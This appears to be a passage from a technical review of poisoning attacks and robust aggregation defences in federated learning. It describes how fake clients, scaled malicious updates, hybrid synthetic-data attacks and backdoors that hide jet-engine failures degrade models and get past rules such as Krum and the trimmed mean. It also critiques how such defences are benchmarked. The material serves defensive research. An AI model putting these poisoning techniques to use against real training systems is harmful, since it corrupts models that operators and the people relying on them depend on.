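All these calculations start from a known upper limit on the share of attackers. An operator might base that limit on how many devices an attacker could plausibly break into, but an attacker may not need to break into any. Cao and Gong (2022) point out in *MPAF* that one computer can run many emulated Android phones, each joining as a separate client.

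Fake clients have no genuine training data, so the attack uses only the model the server sends out. The attacker picks a model with random parameters, w′, and every fake client sends λ·(w′ − w), which points from the current model w towards w′. The scaling factor λ was a million in most tests. Because the target w′ never changes, the fake updates from different rounds add up instead of cancelling.

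With 1,000 genuine clients, ten fakes reduced a model trained with plain averaging to random guessing. On the Purchase dataset, 100 fakes lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean by 32%, and 250 lowered it by 49%. The server knew the exact number of fakes and trimmed accordingly, so a correct f̂ did not prevent the damage. This is probably because all the fake values for a parameter lie on the same side. Trimming removes them but also removes as many honest values from the other side, which leaves the average biased towards w′.

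Cao and Gong did not test Krum. Krum should easily reject updates scaled up by a factor of a million, so an attacker would have to choose a much smaller scaling factor λ.

#### What attackers cost

Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr (2024) compare the cost of fake and compromised clients in *Fake or Compromised?*. They assume that an attacker can rent a hijacked device for $1 and that one device in 100 runs the target application and holds real data. A hundred compromised clients then cost $10,000, because the attacker has to rent 10,000 devices to find them, while fake clients cost $1 each.

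They also propose a hybrid attack, in which the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data and gives the synthetic images to many fake clients. The fake clients can then estimate what honest updates look like and compute an attack against the server's aggregation rule. The table gives the highest accuracy reached on CIFAR-10 under the coordinate-wise median when 20% of clients were malicious and the server sampled 25 clients per round.

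| Malicious clients | Cost | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 251 fake | $251 | 32.8% |
| 1 compromised, 249 fake | $250 | 13.3% |
| 5 compromised, 244 fake | $500 | 11.5% |
| 200 compromised | $20,000 | 10.6% |

Fake clients helped by one compromised client did almost as much harm as 200 compromised clients, at about an eightieth of the cost. The prices are assumptions, but the ratio depends mainly on how few hijacked devices run the application.

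At these prices, an attacker could also exceed any limit the operator sets. With 1,000 honest clients, 998 fakes are enough to violate Krum's condition n > 2f + 2, and three more give the attacker a majority. No value of f̂ can then protect the model, so the operator has to control who can join. Mozaffari and colleagues write that Gboard and Siri have protections against mass fake accounts, but that applications built on third-party code may be vulnerable to them.

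## How robust aggregation is tested

Ordinary training seldom satisfies the proofs' assumptions, so an operator choosing an aggregation rule has to rely largely on published experiments. Many of these use a similar setup, in which Krum is one of the baselines, the server knows f, about 20% of clients are attackers, the data are small images, and the attacks come from a short list of published ones.

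### How the usual test took shape

Testing with small images and a known number of attackers, f, dates back to the first Krum experiments in 2017. Blanchard and colleagues gave the server the true f and trained on MNIST, with the data distributed at random. In 2018 El Mhamdi and colleagues added CIFAR10 and designed an attack to get past Krum, which made Krum an obvious target for new attacks and baseline for new defences. In 2019 Baruch and colleagues compared Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and averaging under a single attack.

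In the first Krum experiments, a third of the clients were Byzantine. Tests with 20% Byzantine clients came slightly later. Khan and colleagues, who use 20%, call it a common benchmark and cite four papers. The oldest is by Fang and colleagues (2019), who placed 20 attackers among 100 clients.

Researchers settled on a common list of attacks around 2020, when Karimireddy and colleagues tested bucketing against label flipping, bit flipping, *A Little Is Enough*, inner product manipulation and mimic. Allouah and colleagues used almost the same five in 2023. A shared list lets readers compare papers, but its attacks usually predate the defence being tested, which can make the defence look safer than it is. Fang and colleagues had already shown this with Krum, which looked safe on MNIST until they computed an attack specifically against it.

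### Fifty defence papers

Khan and colleagues surveyed how 50 defence papers tested their methods. They report that about half used identically distributed data, about 40% relied on simple attacks such as random noise or label flipping, and about 40% trained with FedSGD instead of the faster FedAvg. Only 24% tested a cross-device setting, and 4% reported results for individual clients.

Their abstract also states that around 30% of the papers used MNIST alone, but their own classification lists only six such papers, or 12%, and 35 that used MNIST in some form. The classification also lists a 2018 defence as tested against *A Little Is Enough*, which appeared in 2019, so its details should be treated with some caution.

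Some of the weak testing reflects the age of the surveyed papers, since a defence from 2018 could not have been tested against the stronger attacks of 2021. Still, only three of the 50 papers list the attack by Shejwalkar and Houmansadr that searches for the largest shift a rule will accept.

### The same defences in other set-ups

Khan and colleagues then re-tested FLDetector, the trimmed mean and FedRecover, changing one part of the set-up at a time. Their adaptive attack evaded FLDetector.

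Whether the trimmed mean appeared robust could depend on the dataset alone. With FedAvg and 20% attackers, Fang and colleagues' attack reduced its accuracy by at most two points on MNIST but by up to 50% on CIFAR10.

The training algorithm also mattered. In the original FedRecover study, which trained on MNIST with FedSGD for 2,000 rounds, the attack lowered accuracy from 96% to 81%. Khan and colleagues used FedAvg and reached 98% in 50 rounds, and the attack lowered accuracy only to 96%. They argue that faster training gives attackers less time. But each FedAvg update also averages the noise of many batches, which makes malicious updates harder to hide. Because training speed and noise both changed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

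The method used to make data uneven also affects the result. Fang and colleagues' split favours one class in each group of clients. Clients in the same group hold similar data, and all clients hold about the same amount. The main alternative draws each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives clients very different amounts of data and leaves many without some classes. Khan and colleagues, who consider the Dirichlet split closer to real federated data, compared both splits on Fashion-MNIST with the trimmed mean.

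| How the data were split | No attack | Fang and colleagues' attack |
|---|---|---|
| Groups, least uneven | 89% | 84% |
| Groups, most uneven | 84% | 75% |
| Dirichlet, least uneven | 88% | 80% |
| Dirichlet, most uneven | 86% | 59% |

The two most uneven data splits look equally hard without an attack, but under attack the trimmed mean loses 9 percentage points of accuracy on one and 27 on the other. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's attack lowered accuracy on the second split further, to 51%.

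#### Repairing a poisoned model

FedRecover repairs a model after an attack, once the server has identified the attackers. The server repeats the training without them, using the updates it stored during the original training. Because the repaired model differs from the original, the server adjusts each stored update with the kind of Hessian estimate that FLDetector uses. It asks clients for exact updates only in the first rounds, at regular intervals and at the end, or when an estimate looks abnormal.

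On MNIST, the attack lowered accuracy from 92% to 80%, and FedRecover brought it back to 91%. Even with FedRecover, accuracy stayed 11 points below its level without an attack on FEMNIST and 19 points below on CIFAR10.

Khan and colleagues also compared FedRecover with retraining from scratch with the honest clients. In a run of 200 rounds, FedRecover needed exact updates in about 40 and reached roughly 76% accuracy. Forty rounds of fresh training reached roughly 80%, without the stored history that FedRecover needs, which took about 200 gigabytes for one MNIST model. FedRecover also depends on identifying attackers correctly. When the server missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly removed 30% of the honest clients, FedRecover reached only 67% accuracy on FEMNIST, compared with 66% for the poisoned model.

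#### What overall accuracy hides

Overall accuracy can understate an attack's effect when one class dominates the data. On ordinary CIFAR10, the attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy from 70.8% to 42.7%. Khan and colleagues then removed 90% of the images from every class but one. Overall accuracy fell less, from 68% to 48%, because the model still recognised the dominant class fairly well. The average of the ten classes' accuracies fell from 52% to 27%.

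Individual clients differ too. On FEMNIST the attack lowered overall accuracy from 82% to 66%, and most clients ended up below 66%.

### How many attackers are realistic

Most of these criticisms suggest that tests are too easy for defences to pass. Shejwalkar and colleagues had earlier argued in *Back to the Drawing Board* that tests are too generous to attackers. Two of them later worked on the survey with Khan. The two positions are compatible because a test can include too many attackers and still give them a poor attack.

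Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that, in large phone systems, a realistic attacker could compromise no more than 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. In an app with a billion installations, those limits are a million and 100,000 phones. They justify the lower figure mainly on economic grounds. To tamper with updates, an attacker has to buy phones at about $25 each and unlock them, or rent or build a network of hijacked ones, then evade malware checks and keep up with changes to the app. Anyone with that much access could earn more from stolen passwords or advertising fraud. An insider who could reach a tenth of the clients would probably also control the server, which the usual threat model assumes is honest.

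These limits are estimates based on surveys of deployed systems and discussions among specialists, not measurements. Two of the four authors worked at Google. The limits also depend on the operator keeping out fake accounts. At the prices Mozaffari and colleagues assumed, 100,000 fake clients would cost only $100,000.

#### Results at realistic shares

The experiments used 34,000 clients for FEMNIST, 5,000 for Purchase and 1,000 for CIFAR10, with 25 to 50 sampled per round. Shejwalkar and colleagues also built a stronger attack, in which each attacker trains the model to increase its loss, then rescales the update to do as much damage as the server's aggregation rule allows.

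At realistic shares of malicious clients, no attack lowered accuracy by more than about one point under norm bounding, the trimmed mean or m-Krum, the repeated version of Krum. Raising the share to 1% made little difference in most settings. In a 5,000-round run with 0.1% malicious clients, m-Krum and the trimmed mean were unaffected, and norm bounding lost less than 5% in accuracy. On FEMNIST with 10% malicious clients, norm bounding even did better than the trimmed mean. Because norm bounding takes no more computation than averaging, Shejwalkar and colleagues question whether phone systems need anything more elaborate.

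These tests excluded ordinary Krum because its accuracy was low even without attackers. On unevenly distributed CIFAR10 data, it reached 46.9%, compared with 86.6% for averaging and 86.2% for m-Krum. A new defence that beats Krum on such data may therefore owe its lead to Krum's low accuracy without attackers.

#### Averaging and the choice of metric

More surprisingly, the paper claims that plain averaging is also highly robust at these shares. For FEMNIST, its introduction reports a ten-point loss from model poisoning and a two-point loss from data poisoning, while its results section reports about two and five points, respectively.

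The metric weakens the claim under either set, because Shejwalkar and colleagues recorded the highest accuracy the model reached in any round. To attack averaging, their attackers multiply updates by enormous factors, such as 10²⁰, and the researchers observe that a single such update prevents any further learning. If attackers control 0.01% of clients, such an update arrives about once in 200 rounds, and the FEMNIST runs lasted 500 rounds. The highest accuracy then largely measures how far training had got before the model collapsed.

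The figure has some practical meaning, because an operator who keeps earlier versions of the model could go back to one. But it doesn't show that training converges under attack, and an application that trains for 10,000 rounds would receive such an update about 50 times. The results for norm bounding are better evidence, because limiting the length of updates removes this attack.

#### A larger test of averaging

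Khan and colleagues tested a larger federation, in which 342,477 users of the programming site Stack Overflow served as clients for a language model. The server sampled 50 clients per round for 1,500 rounds and averaged their updates. Fang and colleagues' attack substantially damaged the model when 20% of clients were attackers, but had no effect when fewer than 5% were. Khan and colleagues present this result as support for testing at scale.

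This experiment is weaker support than it seems, because its attack was probably weak, a fault that Khan and colleagues find in other experiments. With 2% attackers, about 64% of rounds include at least one, and one is enough to control the average. An attack that does no damage under these conditions must be far from the worst possible. The server also used the optimiser Adam, which rescales every step and may have weakened the malicious ones.

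Neither paper settles the question for a small consortium of banks or hospitals. For this setting, Shejwalkar and colleagues tested only data poisoning by the institutions' customers, and found that it had no effect, even under averaging. They did not test break-ins at the institutions themselves.

### When attackers can change only their data

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) concluded in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* that, for a large class of problems, defending against clients that may send any vector is not excessive, even if the realistic threat is only poisoned data.

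They assume that a small gradient implies a nearly minimal loss: the squared gradient is at least 2μ times the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum. As before, G² limits the spread between honest clients' gradients. They proved that no gradient-based method can guarantee an excess loss below the order of

(f/n) · G²/μ

even if the f attackers only choose their data and run the normal training code on them. The trimmed mean with client momentum reaches this order against fully Byzantine clients. The power to write updates directly therefore gains an attacker at most a constant factor in the final worst-case error.

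An example shows why data are enough. Suppose a model has one parameter, and each client's loss is half the squared distance between that parameter and the value in the client's records. Sixteen clients hold only the value 0, and four hold only the value 2.24.

- If those four are attackers, the best parameter is 0.
- If they are honest and four of the others are attackers, the best parameter is 4 × 2.24 / 16 = 0.56.

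The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so its choice is off by at least 0.28 in one of them. The attackers only had to fill in false records to make the two cases indistinguishable to the server.

The bounds on training time also agree fairly well. In both threat models, the part caused by noisy gradients grows in proportion to 1 + f, where f is the number of attackers, so four attackers make it five times as large as it would be with none. The bound for Byzantine clients has an extra factor that depends on the shape of the loss, and Farhadkhani and colleagues match the two bounds only when that factor is moderate.

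They also considered poisoned examples spread evenly across all clients. If a share b/m of every client's examples is poisoned, the unavoidable error is of the order (b/m)·σ²/μ, where σ² is the noise of a single example's gradient. They infer that the same number of poisoned examples usually does more harm when concentrated in a few clients. This holds when clients differ from each other more than the examples within a single client do. That condition is plausible for hospitals that treat different diseases, but less obvious for phones full of varied photographs.

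The lower bound describes the hardest problem in the class, so it is consistent with experiments in which data poisoning achieves little. Flipping labels on handwritten digits may be far from that worst case. An operator would also count the extra computation and the accuracy that a robust rule loses when nobody attacks, but the result compares only guarantees. The matching guarantee is for the trimmed mean and doesn't extend to Krum.

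### Fifteen attacks and seventeen defences

Experiments on such questions are hard to combine because each paper chooses its own set-up. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), put 15 attacks and 17 defences into one program. Eight of the attacks are untargeted and tamper with updates, while the other seven aim to cause chosen errors, mostly through backdoors. Pairing every attack with every defence on MNIST and CIFAR-10, with either shuffled or uneven data and either of two training algorithms, gives 2,040 settings.

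The table gives averages over all attacks of each kind, for plain averaging and six of the defences. FLAME is a backdoor defence that groups updates by angle, shortens the long ones and adds noise. Better defences have higher accuracy and a lower success rate for targeted attacks.

| Rule | Accuracy, untargeted, MNIST | Accuracy, untargeted, CIFAR-10 | Targeted success, MNIST | Targeted success, CIFAR-10 |
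|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 62.4% | 57.2% | 76.7% | 57.9% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% | 29.1% | 9.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% | 32.5% | 8.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% | 42.4% | 54.5% |
| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% | 18.8% | 46.3% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% | 53.2% | 17.6% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% | 22.2% | 17.9% |

Krum and Multi-Krum rank 15th and 16th of 18 aggregation rules against untargeted attacks on MNIST, below plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, targeted attacks succeed less often against these two than against any other rule tested. FLTrust has the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10 under untargeted attacks, but nearly half of the targeted attacks against it succeed.

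This is an odd result for a rule whose guarantee doesn't cover backdoors. The choice of attacks probably explains much of it. Several of the targeted attacks enlarge the malicious update, and Krum rejects distant updates easily. None of the targeted attacks uses Krum's score as Krum-Proxy does, and Krum-Proxy defeated Krum on the same dataset.

#### Where the ranking changes

The next table lists CIFAR-10 accuracies under untargeted attacks. In Zhang and colleagues' setup, FedOpt has clients make several local passes and is effectively FedAvg with equal weights.

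| Training and data | Averaging | Krum | Multi-Krum | Median | FLTrust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedSGD, shuffled | 57.4% | 65.8% | 67.1% | 71.4% | 75.4% |
| FedSGD, uneven | 51.1% | 43.9% | 46.0% | 61.0% | 69.3% |
| FedOpt, shuffled | 63.5% | 73.7% | 73.6% | 71.7% | 72.7% |
| FedOpt, uneven | 56.8% | 57.5% | 71.5% | 71.0% | 70.8% |

On uneven data, Multi-Krum scores five points lower than averaging when training uses FedSGD, but almost 15 points higher with FedOpt, where it is the best of the five rules tested. A paper could therefore accurately report that Multi-Krum does worse or better than averaging, depending on which of the two it used.

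Zhang and colleagues conclude that attacks on updates do more harm under FedSGD, which agrees with the tests by Khan and colleagues. But the share of attackers seems to have changed along with the algorithm. The FedOpt runs had four attackers among 20 clients (20%), while the FedSGD runs appear to have had 24 among 50 (48%). If so, the larger share of attackers could explain some of the extra harm. With 24 attackers, 50 clients are also one too few for Krum's guarantee, and Bulyan would need 99.

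Such limits may also explain why bucketing came last on both datasets, since four attackers among 20 clients can corrupt more buckets than Krum tolerates.

#### Attacks that share only a name

Random noise and reversed updates were among the most damaging attacks in the benchmark. On CIFAR-10, they lowered average accuracy from 71.2% to 50.3% and 54.2% respectively, while *A Little Is Enough* lowered it only to 70.1%. These averages cover all the defences, including several that crude attacks defeat easily. An attacker facing Krum would not choose random noise, so the results do not necessarily contradict the advice to avoid simple attacks.

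*A Little Is Enough* performed weakly because Zhang and colleagues calculated the size of its shift, z, with a formula that gives a small value. For four attackers among 20 clients, z is about 0.16, roughly a tenth of the 1.5 that Baruch and colleagues used on MNIST. The formula depends only on the numbers of clients and attackers, although Zhang and colleagues say that the attack adapts poorly to different datasets.

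They also mistakenly criticise Shejwalkar and colleagues for studying only model poisoning by small groups. The earlier paper also tested data poisoning and attacker fractions of up to 10%.

### A backdoor in aircraft-engine data

Most of the tests so far use image classification. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (Mitra, Nipu and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated sensor records from NASA of jet engines running until they fail. Four operators jointly train a model that predicts each engine's remaining life and classifies its fault. Some operators' engines have one type of fault and others' have two, so honest operators send different updates.

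In one tested attack, a malicious operator plants a backdoor that masks failures when particular sensor values appear. When updates were averaged, the backdoor succeeded 94.9% of the time, with no statistically significant change in the model's performance on clean data. Another attack, which reversed and enlarged updates, ruined the model's predictions in every run. A test that measured only prediction error would therefore detect the second attack but miss the backdoor.

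Krum reduced the backdoor's success rate about tenfold. When two of the four operators attacked, Krum was the only one of four rules that withstood the attack, and the trimmed mean and the median failed completely. Keeping the final part of each operator's model private gave no protection by itself, but combining this with Krum on the shared part reduced the backdoor's success rate to 2.8%, with a small loss of accuracy.

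Four clients are too few for Krum's guarantee to apply even with one attacker, so these results support Krum less strongly than they appear to. With n = 4 and f = 1, each score covers a single neighbour, so the two closest updates always tie for the lowest score and the client number decides between them. Two attackers who sent identical updates would each score zero and beat any honest pair whose updates differed. Krum withstood the coordinated attack, so that attack presumably did not exploit this. Mitra and colleagues themselves warn that Krum would probably not withstand a 2026 attack that poisons only a few critical layers and gets past Multi-Krum.

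### What a test has to disclose

For a reader to check a claim of robustness, a paper has to disclose at least the following:

- The number of clients, how many the server samples, how many are attackers, and the f that the server uses. A reader can then see whether each rule was within its own limits.
- The method and parameter used to split the data, as well as each rule's accuracy on that split without attackers. Otherwise a rule's ordinary losses look like damage from the attack.
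- The training algorithm, batch size, local steps, number of rounds and any learning rate tuned for one rule only. Authors could also report how widely honest updates spread compared with the length of their average, which would show directly how much room attackers had.
- What the attackers know and how large their shifts are, in numbers. At least one attack should target the rule under test, and averaging should face an attack that suits averaging.
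- The result for each attack separately. A rule that keeps 90% accuracy under seven attacks and 10% under the eighth averages 80%, but an attacker will choose the eighth.
- Whether accuracy comes from the last round or the best one, together with accuracy per class and, where backdoors matter, their success rate.
- The result of every run, with its random seed. Krum uses one client's whole update, so a backdoor may take hold completely in one run and not at all in the next. An average success rate of 9.5% could mean 9.5% in each of ten runs, or 95% in one and zero in the other nine.
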